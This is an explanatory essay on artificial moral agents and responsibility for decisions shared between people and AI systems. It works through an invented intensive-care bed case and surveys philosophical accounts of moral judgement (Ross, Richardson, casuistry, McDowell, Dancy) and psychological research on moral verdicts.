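# Artificial Moral Agents: Moral Judgement in Concrete Situations and Responsibility for Decisions Shared with AI

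## The two questions, the basic terms and an example

An artificial moral agent is an AI system that makes moral decisions without a human deciding each one. The textbook example is a self-driving car that cannot stop in time and must hit one of two groups of people. Another is software that ranks patients for treatment. Machine ethics, the branch of ethics that studies such systems, asks what moral standards they should follow and whether anyone should build them.

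The subject raises two main questions. One is whether an AI system can judge what is right in a particular situation as a human being can. The other is who is morally responsible, and to what extent, when people and AI systems reach a decision together.

The answer about responsibility depends partly on the answer about judgement. Only a moral agent can bear moral responsibility, so an AI system that is not one bears none for a decision, however large its part in it. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey of the field by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports a version of this point from the philosopher John Sullins, that if robots are only tools, moral responsibility always stays with whoever uses them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes the dominant view that AI systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose to act differently. On that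 view, responsibility must lie either with people and institutions or with nobody, and philosophers call the second possibility the responsibility gap.

The dependence is only partial. An AI system might reach excellent moral conclusions and still not be something anyone could sensibly blame. If a system were responsible for what it did, that would not clear the people who worked with it, just as one surgeon's fault does not clear another. The quality of the system's judgement also matters for those people, since relying on a good adviser is easier to defend than relying on a bad one.

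### One bed and two patients

In this invented case, a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, Mr Hale and Ms Ortiz. An AI system estimates that Mr Hale has a 70% chance of survival with the bed and Ms Ortiz a 55% chance, and it ranks Mr Hale first. Dr Lind approves the ranking. Mr Hale gets the bed and Ms Ortiz dies. That morning, Mr Hale had told a nurse that he did not want ventilation (a machine to breathe for him). His refusal was not in the record, and Dr Lind did not know about it. A company built the system and the hospital bought it.

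The two percentages give each patient's chance with the bed but not without it, so they do not settle who should have had it. Suppose that on an ordinary ward Mr Hale would have had a 60% chance and Ms Ortiz 10%. The bed would then add 10 percentage points to Mr Hale's chance and 45 to Ms Ortiz's, and a doctor who wanted to save as many lives as possible would choose Ms Ortiz. Mr Hale's refusal raises a different difficulty, because the estimate of 70% may have assumed ventilation, which he was not willing to have.

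### Moral agents and moral machines

"Moral judgement" can mean a conclusion about what is right, wrong or required in a given situation, such as "Ms Ortiz should have the bed". It can also mean the ability to reach such conclusions well, as when colleagues praise a doctor's judgement. Moral reasoning is the thinking that leads from the facts and the relevant moral considerations to such a conclusion. A hybrid decision is one to which at least one person and at least one AI system contribute. The bed decision was hybrid because the system produced the ranking and Dr Lind approved it.

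An agent is something that performs acts. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. On Himma's account, only people can deliberate on reasons. According to Brey's (2014) summary of the standard philosophical notion, a moral agent has three features: it can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

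That definition includes responsibility, so a machine that reasoned flawlessly about right and wrong but could not be responsible for anything would not meet it. Some definitions are looser. Reiter and colleagues quote one that requires only that an artificial moral agent be capable of moral behaviour, or at least of avoiding immoral behaviour. Calling a system an "artificial moral agent" therefore leaves open whether it is a moral agent in the full sense.

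A classification by the philosopher James Moor helps to separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones. In Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which counts software as robots too, the weakest kind is the ethical-impact agent, a machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. One example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are near the ground and the cash machine that checks an account before paying out. Vices can also be built in, as when a virus configures a computer to send spam.

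An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots are an example, since they consult three ranked laws before acting (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself). In Moor's phrase, such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to it. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements across many situations, but it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something) too. The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit agents were too modest a goal.

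Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The system in the bed case is at least an ethical-impact agent. If it only sorts patients by estimated survival, it is an implicit agent at most, because its designers made the moral choice to put the patient more likely to survive first before either patient arrived. An explicit agent must be able to take in a fact such as Mr Hale's refusal, treat it as a reason, and revise the ranking accordingly.

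Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use the term "functional morality" for a machine's capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. They place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy and a little ethical sensitivity, but all of that sensitivity comes from its designers, so Wallach and Allen credit such devices only with "operational morality". An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and almost no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a computer program for teaching medical ethics, has a good deal of ethical sensitivity and almost no autonomy. Both count as functionally moral to some degree. According to an article in Philosophy Now, functional morality becomes necessary once designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. Designers can settle the right response in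 advance only for situations they foresee.

Language models fit that description. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers, ratings and other methods, so that it responds to questions and instructions instead of continuing the text. No programmer writes its replies to moral questions in advance. Language models now also take actions. Porter and colleagues note that, with access to tools and services, they can serve as the core of systems that pursue complex goals independently over long periods. The ranking system in the bed case might be a language model or a much narrower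 statistical program.

### Four senses of "responsible"

When Ms Ortiz's family asks who is responsible, they could mean several things, and the answer can depend on which they mean. In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) distinguishes role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, and Porter and colleagues use much the same four. Both accounts draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. Tognazzini's example is a new father's duty to help care for his child. Dr Lind has duties towards both patients, and the company that built the ranking system presumably had a duty to test it. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties.

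Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for it with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Ms Ortiz went without the bed because only one was free, the system put Mr Hale first, and Dr Lind approved that ranking. Together these conditions were enough, but they would not have been if either the ranking or the approval had been missing, so the system and Dr Lind were both causes. It is less certain that the decision caused her death, because by the system's own estimate she had a 45% chance of dying even with the bed.

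Legal responsibility is liability to a sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, whereas institutions do have that status. Ms Ortiz's family could therefore try to sue the hospital or the company, but not the software.

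To be morally responsible for an act or outcome is to be related to it in a way that can make praise or blame appropriate. This requires general capacities that normal adults have and very young children lack. A young child can therefore cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out.

A person can be morally responsible for something without being legally guilty of an offence, and the reverse is also possible. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, gives English examples. Someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is morally responsible for the damage but not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. Conversely, a drunk man whom police officers carry into the street commits the offence of being found drunk in a highway, although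 he did not go there by his own act.

### Answering for an outcome and deserving blame for it

Moral responsibility further divides into answerability and blameworthiness. A person is answerable for an act if others can properly ask them for their reasons, and blameworthy if they deserve blame for it. In the example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, I drive into your parked car. You may demand an explanation at once, but you should not blame me until you have heard it. If I swerved to avoid a small boy, I was justified. If the steering failed on a well-maintained car, the damage was not justified, but I am excused. If I swerved to avoid a snail, I can give you a reason, but it is a bad one. Answerability creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation can defeat. If an unforeseeable fit had left me unconscious at the wheel, I would not even be answerable, because I would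 not have done anything.

On the usual view, a person is to blame for something only if two conditions are met. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, enough about it. If a child barges into me and I fall against your vase, I lack control. If I open a door and hit the vase you have just put behind it, I don't know the vase is there and can't be expected to know. In both cases I help to cause the breakage but am not to blame.

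Philosophers disagree about where these conditions apply. For Porter and colleagues, an act is morally attributable to someone only if they had control and knowledge, and attributability makes it reasonable to ask them for reasons. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* treats moral answerability as stricter, because I must answer even for harm that I do through blameless ignorance, and the ignorance is then part of my answer. Suppose that Dr Lind could not have known of Mr Hale's refusal or foreseen the harm that followed from missing it. On the stricter view, Dr Lind still owes Ms Ortiz's family an explanation. On Porter and colleagues' conditions, Dr Lind is not morally responsible for that harm, though a doctor's duties might require an explanation anyway. The stricter view seems closer to how families and doctors treat each other after a death.

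The control condition seems easy to meet in the bed case, provided that Dr Lind had a real opportunity to reject the ranking. Whether Dr Lind knew enough is harder to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a wall button he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him. On the common view, it would excuse him much less if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, because the ignorance would then be his own fault. Dr Lind knew that approving the ranking would leave Ms Ortiz without the bed, but did not know that Mr Hale had refused ventilation. That ignorance may be no excuse if doctors on the ward normally ask about such wishes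 before they fill a bed and Dr Lind did not ask.

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls volitionists, argue that not asking would be blameworthy only if Dr Lind was aware, at that moment, that it was wrong and might leave something important unknown. People who forget to ask are seldom aware of this, so on this view people are to blame for mistakes made in ignorance much less often than most of us suppose. Critics answer with the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though the allergy never came to mind. If that is right, Dr Lind could also be blameworthy for not asking a question that never came to mind.

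## How philosophers explain judgement in particular cases

Philosophers have given at least six accounts of how a person gets from the facts of a case to a conclusion about what to do. They range from accounts that rely mostly on rules to accounts that rely on them very little. The differences are easiest to see if Dr Lind is well informed, so suppose that the nurse passes on Mr Hale's refusal before the decision, and that the bed really would add 45 percentage points to Ms Ortiz's chance of survival and only 10 to Mr Hale's. On those facts, most of the accounts support giving the bed to Ms Ortiz, but they differ on how Dr Lind should reach that conclusion.

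### Applying principles

The simplest account treats judgement as deduction from two premises, a principle and the facts of the case. Dr Lind chooses Ms Ortiz if the principle is that a scarce bed should go to the patient whose chance of survival it raises most, and Mr Hale if the principle is that the bed should go to the patient most likely to survive with it. A defender of this account needs a moral theory to say which principle is correct. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow.

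A correct moral principle may still be of little use for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right, from guides, which people should follow when they decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success on the stock market, but an investor does better with a guide such as "have a diversified portfolio". Many utilitarians regard their principle only as a standard, because nobody can work out all the consequences of an act in time to choose. Dr Lind might therefore do more good by following a simple triage rule than by trying to calculate which choice would produce the most happiness.

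Kant saw a difficulty that affects both standards and guides. *Reflections of Reason* quotes his definition of the power of judgement as the faculty of "determining whether something stands under a given rule or not". Because rules are general, someone has to recognise that a particular case falls under one. Suppose Dr Lind accepts that doctors must not ventilate a competent patient who refuses. Mr Hale's remark to the nurse may have been such a refusal, or he may have been frightened and wanted reassurance. A further rule could state that a refusal counts only if the patient understands what will happen without the treatment. Dr Lind must then judge whether Mr Hale understood, and a rule for judging that would need another rule for applying it.

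The regress stops only when somebody applies a rule without consulting another one. Kant drew this conclusion in a 1793 essay, quoted in *Theory and practice* (2001), which says that "an act of judgement" must supplement the general rule. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (2026) finds the same division in Kant's ethics, where practical reason derives an action from an abstract principle and practical judgement determines whether an action falls under it. This doesn't count against having principles, but it does mean that even the most rule-bound doctor needs an ability to apply rules that the rules themselves cannot supply.

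### Weighing duties without a formula

Principles also conflict. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists seven types of prima facie duty: keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning services, seeing that people's happiness matches their merit, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring others. Each is binding unless another morally important feature of the act outweighs it. A prima facie duty is a real feature of the act, though Ross concedes that the Latin suggests only a first impression. It remains real when another duty prevails, much as gravity still pulls on a body that other forces are moving the opposite way.

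Ross mainly argued against the view that only the amount of good matters. Suppose that keeping my promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, with everything else equal. If only the total counted, I ought to break the promise, and Ross doubts that anyone really thinks so. Utilitarians answer that everything else is never equal, because a broken promise damages trust. Ross replies that we can increase the good for B until it just outweighs that damage, and breaking the promise for so small a surplus will still seem wrong. He adds that a promise between two men dying alone together still binds, even though it can have no effect on general trust.

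Suppose that yesterday Dr Lind promised Mr Hale the next free bed. The duty to keep promises favours Mr Hale, and the duty to do good favours Ms Ortiz. Ross offers no formula for comparing them. He says only that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and return services are strong, and that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. For the rest, he quotes Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." Dr Lind has to study the situation until one duty seems more pressing. The bed would add 35 percentage points more for Ms Ortiz than for Mr Hale, a far larger difference than 1,001 against 1,000, so Dr Lind would presumably choose her. Dr Lind should then feel some compunction towards Mr Hale and try to make up for the broken promise.

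Ross thinks the general principles are as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, at least to a mature person who thinks about them, but a verdict on a particular act is never more than a probable opinion. He compares reaching a verdict to judging a poem, since nobody can deduce the beauty of the whole from a list of its merits and faults. He answers the complaint that this leaves people without a method by saying that his rivals are no better off, because anyone who wants to produce the most good must still decide whether some piece of knowledge is worth more than some pleasure. That is a fair reply to his rivals, but it would not help Dr Lind much in explaining the decision to Mr Hale. Ross's list also has no entry for respecting a patient's refusal, though he did not claim that it was complete, and he might have counted unwanted ventilation as a way of injuring others.

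### Sharper norms and settled cases

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a method between deduction and unaided weighing, which he called specification. When two norms conflict, the person deciding makes one of them more precise, adding a clause about who, when, how or for what purpose, until the conflict disappears. The more precise norm must remain a version of the original. "Give the bed to the patient who will gain most from it" might become "give the bed to the patient who will gain most from the treatment that he or she is willing to accept". Mr Hale's refusal no longer conflicts with the aim of saving lives, because it reduces how much he would gain from the bed. Dr Lind chooses Ms Ortiz and, unlike a follower of Ross, ends up with a norm to state, defend and use again in later cases.

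Many principles have to be made more specific before anyone can use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Onora O'Neill, that teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities. A teacher could know every fact about the students and still have to decide how difficult is too difficult. A more specific principle can settle part of such a question. For instance, the principle that criminals should receive only the punishment they deserve can be made more specific by adding that punishment should be proportional to the crime. A judge then knows to rank crimes by seriousness, but still has to decide how to rank them.

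But a conflict between norms usually has more than one solution. Someone could leave the norm about beds unchanged and qualify the norm about refusals, so that doctors must respect a refusal "unless the patient spoke in panic and will die without the treatment". Richardson's test is coherence, which favours the specification that fits best with everything else we accept on reflection. People still have to judge which one fits best, so the difficult judgement is now about how to word a norm instead of how much weight to give a duty.

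Casuistry works in the other direction, from cases to rules. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived this method, once common among Catholic confessors, in the 1980s. Both had worked with a US commission on the ethics of research on human subjects, whose members could often agree about particular cases even when they disagreed about principles. A casuist starts from a case that almost everyone judges alike and asks how closely the new one resembles it. Doctors do not transfuse an adult Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood for years and clearly refuses it now, but they may well treat a delirious patient who shouts "no" at the sight of a needle. Mr Hale's remark to the nurse falls between these cases, so Dr Lind should find out how considered it was and whether he has said the same before. The decision about the bed is usefully compared to triage after a disaster, when staff pass over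 people who will probably recover unaided and treat those whom only treatment will save. By that analogy, the bed goes to Ms Ortiz.

Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, however, so a casuist must already have some idea of which resemblances matter. People can also agree about a case and be wrong. Not many decades ago, most doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient.

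### Practical wisdom and moral perception

Aristotle held that generalisations about how to act are true only for the most part. A good person relies on practical wisdom instead of a complete code. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what a situation calls for, and it comes from upbringing and experience. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, develops this idea through the example of kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This takes more than sparing people's feelings, because sometimes what matters is that someone has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone else. Recognising those cases takes fairness, so a person must be fair to be properly kind. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability to recognise what situations require.

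McDowell denies that anyone could write this ability down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, their own author would come across cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the common feeling that judgements made without a rule cannot be consistent and are only a string of separate reactions. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced of having done the same thing throughout. Nothing in the earlier steps ruled this out. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people will not do this, but that our confidence is based on a shared sense of what is similar to what, not on a mechanism in the mind that guarantees the next step. If arithmetic depends on such a sense, depending on it is not a defect in moral judgement.

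That argument applies wherever people use concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so it identifies nothing special about morality. "Add 2" is also a good rule. The example therefore removes one reason for insisting that morality must be codifiable (able to be stated fully in rules that need no further judgement), but it does not show that morality is uncodifiable. For that, McDowell relies on the observation that codes keep producing wrong answers, which is plausible but falls short of proof. Others have since used the idea that morality is uncodifiable to argue against moral machines. Sison and Redín (2021), for example, deny in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that a system bound to its algorithm can be ethical.

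McDowell also explains how a person without a ranking of concerns can choose between them. Suppose a friend is in trouble on the night of a good party. Someone who cares about both friends and parties could act on either concern. A good person sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact, the one that stands out, and stays to talk. Often the other considerations are "silenced", in McDowell's term, which means that they are no reason at all in this situation, rather than a weaker reason. A truly courageous person, for example, does not weigh the danger against the duty to stay. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell's account of moral reasons, including silencing, against a Kantian objection.

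Silencing fits Mr Hale's refusal of the ventilator but not the choice between the patients. If his refusal is sound, the fact that a ventilator would improve his chances is no reason to put him on one, and a doctor who felt torn about it would not have fully understood the refusal. In the choice between patients, whoever goes without the bed still had a claim to it, and Dr Lind ought to mind that they went without, as Ross would expect.

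Iris Murdoch and Lawrence Blum put even more weight on what happens before a decision. In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Murdoch complains that moral philosophers had "theorized away" plain facts, such as that an unexamined life can be virtuous. In the essay's best-known example, a woman thinks her daughter-in-law common and childish but always treats her well. She wonders whether she is being snobbish or jealous, looks again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and fresh. She has made moral progress although her behaviour has not changed. Blum imagines two seated passengers on an underground train who can both see a woman standing with heavy shopping bags. Only one notices that she is uncomfortable, so the other never considers whether to offer her a seat.

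On this account, most of Dr Lind's moral work comes before the choice. A doctor must notice that the system's estimates leave out the patients' chances without the bed, and that nobody has recorded what Mr Hale wants. A doctor with excellent principles who missed both points would reason correctly and still choose the wrong patient. Still, the comparison with perception does not rule out background principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have observed that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

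### Dancy's argument for particularism

Jonathan Dancy took the suspicion of moral codes furthest. According to *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, his early work denied that substantial, finite and exceptionless moral principles exist. His later version of particularism is that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of such principles. Hooker (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Dancy's philosophy, describes particularism as the view that moral reasoning is better off without universal principles. One motive for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers have looked for true moral principles throughout history, but no principle has won wide agreement.

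In outline, Dancy's argument runs as follows:

1. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or count for nothing, in another.
2. So principles cannot fix what a feature counts for in every case.
3. People nevertheless often judge particular cases correctly.
4. So sound moral judgement does not need principles.

The opening premise is called holism about reasons. Dancy supports it with examples. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure makes things worse. Having borrowed a book from you usually gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. Dancy adds that other kinds of reasons clearly work this way. If something looks red to me, I usually have a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things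 look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it isn't. He thinks it would be odd if only moral reasons worked differently.

Holism depends on a distinction between a reason and the conditions that affect it. Dancy calls a fact an enabler if it allows another fact to be a reason, and a disabler if it prevents another fact from being one. Other facts make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, your need for help gives me a stronger reason to help you if I am the only person nearby. A disabled reason differs from an outweighed one because it has no force.

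Dancy also denies that any formula leads from the reasons in a case to an overall verdict. Selim Berker objects that this leaves the idea of a reason without clear content. He argues that we understand what it is for a fact to "count in favour" of an act partly because we have some idea of how such facts add up.

### A promise obtained by fraud

Promises are a good test because the principle that we should keep them looks as safe as almost any. Suppose that Dr Lind promised the next bed to Mr Hale's son instead of Mr Hale, after the son lied that a senior colleague had approved it. Dr Lind would not have made the promise without this lie, and later discovers it. For Dancy, the lie disables the promise, which now gives Dr Lind no reason to do anything. A follower of Ross who treats every promise as a prima facie duty must say that the promise still gives Dr Lind a reason to keep it, but that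 other duties outweigh that reason. It would follow that Dr Lind should feel compunction and owes the son some amends, which hardly anyone would believe. On this point Dancy's description fits better than the simple version of Ross's.

A defender of principles can revise the principle to say that we should keep promises we made freely and without being deceived. Whether this works depends on what counts as deception, which Sidgwick examines carefully in *Methods of Ethics*. A promise does not bind if both sides understood it to be conditional on a statement that proves false. Most people would probably say the same of an unconditional promise if everyone understood that it would never have been made without the lie. But the lie may have been only one influence among several. The other person may have hinted at something false without asserting it, or kept quiet about something important,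 which the law often allows a seller to do. Or both sides may have made the same honest mistake, in which case most people would probably hold the promise binding. Sidgwick finds common sense doubtful on all these points.

So the repaired principle is better than the original, but Dr Lind would still need judgement to apply it. This leaves open whether anyone could state a correct principle of finite length. Dancy's own example of a promise that gives no reason to keep it is a promise made under duress, but philosophers also disagree about whether such promises give reasons. Saprai (2019) reports in *Promising Under Duress* Seana Shiffrin's view that a coerced promise can change what the victim has reason to do if the victim proposed it, but not if the coercer dictated it.

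### How generalists reply

Generalists, who think that morality does rest on principles, have attacked the argument at several points. Brad Hooker and Roger Crisp question holism itself. On their view, what Dancy calls a reason is only part of one, and the whole reason includes the conditions. My whole reason to return the book is that I borrowed it from you and it was yours, and that reason does not change from case to case. Dancy answers that the list of conditions would grow until it took in almost the whole situation, and would then be useless to anyone trying to decide. The *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* handout replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of his examples. Sidgwick's catalogue suggests that promises have somewhat more, though they can still be listed.

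McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and deny that it leads to particularism. The principle that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in another's suffering has no exceptions, yet it allows pleasure to count in one case and not in another, as holism requires. Kant arguably held a similar principle, that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. This reply seems to me decisive against the step from holism to the claim that principles cannot fix what features count for, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. Dancy responds that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good simply were being non-malicious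 pleasure, a principle linking the two would be no accident.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person has at least an implicit grasp of principles. A wise person judges well even in situations unlike any met before, which they think would be hard to explain unless a finite number of features could serve as reasons and a finite number of conditions affected them in regular ways. Critics such as Mark Schroeder answer that people gain knowledge in other fields without principles, and that the argument expects too much of wisdom. Perhaps even wise people fail when a situation is new enough.

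Some positions are intermediate. Weak particularism, which Garrett Cullity discusses in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, is the view that some considerations count differently from case to case, while others always count the same way. Rebecca Stangl suggests that a vice always counts against an act, while a virtue such as mercy can sometimes help to make an act wrong. That seems about right for hospitals. It is hard to imagine the cruelty of a treatment ever counting in its favour, but a doctor's mercy to one patient could wrong another.

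Whether people should consult principles when they decide is a separate and more practical question. Hooker argues that people who follow shared rules are easier to predict, and therefore easier to cooperate with. Rules accepted in advance may also protect us from special pleading, the unconscious habit of reading our duties in our own favour. Dancy thinks the only real remedy for this habit is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. David McNaughton calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", because people who rely on them force complicated situations into familiar categories. The generalists have the stronger argument for an intensive-care unit, because patients can read a triage rule and complain if someone breaks it, but have no way to inspect Dr Lind's sensitivity. Research in other fields also suggests that simple rules often outperform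 expert judgement.

Dancy's later claim holds up better against these replies than his earlier one. A person can judge well without being able to state the principles involved, just as a fluent speaker can talk without a grammar book. Principles might still explain why that person judges well.

### Four abilities

Whichever account is correct, a good judge of particular cases needs several abilities, including noticing, interpreting and weighing. Noticing is recognising which facts matter, including facts that nobody has presented. Interpreting is working out what a fact amounts to, for example whether Mr Hale's words to the nurse were a considered refusal. Weighing is deciding how much each consideration counts against the others, as Dr Lind must when a promise favours one patient and the likely benefit favours the other.

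The remaining ability, knowing when a rule does not apply, is easy to confuse with weighing. In an example from Mark Lance and Margaret Little, a player who bluffs in a game where deception is part of the fun needs no excuse for lying, because the usual objection to lying does not apply there. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the next bed goes to the patient with the best chance of survival, and that the estimate for Mr Hale assumed a ventilator. A doctor who treats his refusal as one more item to weigh may decide that his 70% still beats 55%. That doctor has missed that the 70% depends on a treatment Mr Hale will not have, so the rule cannot yet be used to rank him.

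People can have some of these abilities without the others. A student nurse may notice the refusal but have no idea how much weight to give it. A consultant with thirty years' experience may be excellent at weighing the facts in the record but never ask what is missing from it.

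## What psychology has found about moral judgement

Psychologists study how people actually reach moral verdicts, whereas philosophers mostly describe how a person could reach a sound one. Psychologists usually give people short invented cases and change one detail at a time. Their models differ on how much thinking comes before the verdict and what kind of thinking it is.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

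*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a quick, automatic intuition normally produces the verdict and any private reasoning comes afterwards to justify it. If the model is right, Dr Lind's explanation to Ms Ortiz's family could be sincere and still not describe what led to the decision.

The best-known evidence comes from interviews that Haidt and two colleagues held with 30 students in 2000. In one story, a brother and sister of college age, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday, using contraception, and nobody is harmed. Most people who hear the story say at once that it was wrong. The interviewer challenged each reason the students gave, and some of them kept to their verdict after running out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. According to *Reasons or Rationalisations*, the signs researchers look for are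 admitting to having no reasons and falling back on statements such as "it's just wrong" and "because it's incest".

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that people do have reasons to object, since many do not believe the story's assurance that nobody was harmed. Using stricter criteria, they found only one dumbfounded participant. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, replies that they never tested Haidt's actual prediction that harmless offences would leave people dumbfounded more often than harmful ones. The notes also report a successful replication in 2017 and a 2023 study that found dumbfounding among participants from China, India, and North Africa and the Middle East.

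So the effect seems real, but it may not tell us much about ordinary cases. *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments* (2024) found that people gave reasons consistent with their verdicts on cheating, both their own and other people's. That doesn't settle whether the reasons or the verdicts came first, since people who rationalise also produce reasons that fit. Still, incest is an unusual subject, and most people had a firm opinion on it before they read about Julie and Mark, whereas nobody has a ready-made intuition about which of two strangers should get a bed.

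### Trolleys, footbridges and two processes

In the switch case, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into the train's path. Either action results in one death instead of five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man.

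The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. Automatic emotional responses lead people to reject harming one person to save several, and slower, controlled reasoning leads them to approve of it. Pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response, but pulling a lever does not. Greene's first brain-imaging study, in 2001, found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas then associated with emotion, and cases like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) points out that the study found these differences between kinds of case, not between people who gave different answers. Several of the areas also have other functions.

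Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tested the theory more directly. Their 82 participants judged dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in one condition they also pressed a key whenever a 5 appeared. If approving of the sacrifice takes controlled reasoning, the extra task should interfere with it. The task slowed approvals but not refusals, and it did not change how often participants approved.

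Later results have been mixed at best. A reanalysis of the 2001 response times traced the predicted pattern to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the proposed action. Greene accepted the correction in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) but defended the theory on other evidence. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) tested 1,413 people and found that neither time pressure nor a competing task significantly changed how often they gave the utilitarian answer. They gave it in 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% after an enforced delay. Quinlan and Cohen describe another experiment in which people answered at once and then again after thinking. Of those whose final answer was utilitarian, 87.5% had given the same answer the first time. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) still treats the question as open,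 because some studies find fewer utilitarian answers under cognitive load.

Quinlan and Cohen also object to how researchers label people's answers. A researcher who records "push" as utilitarian reasoning assumes what the experiment was supposed to show, since people might push for other reasons or answer at random. Five philosophers examined one widely used set of dilemmas and found that fewer than half of them offered a choice between a utilitarian option and one that respects a moral prohibition.

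The claim that emotion contributes to refusals has held up better. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in social emotion, are more willing than others to push the man. *On the Wrong Track* (2012) observes that the evidence linking utilitarian answers to controlled reasoning is much weaker.

### Learned values and a moral grammar

Fiery Cushman redescribed the two processes using terms from research on learning. Model-free learning attaches a value to a type of action based on how such actions have turned out before. Model-based learning predicts the results of the particular action being considered. Pushing people has usually ended badly and pulling levers has not, so pushing someone feels wrong even to a person who knows that this push would save five lives.

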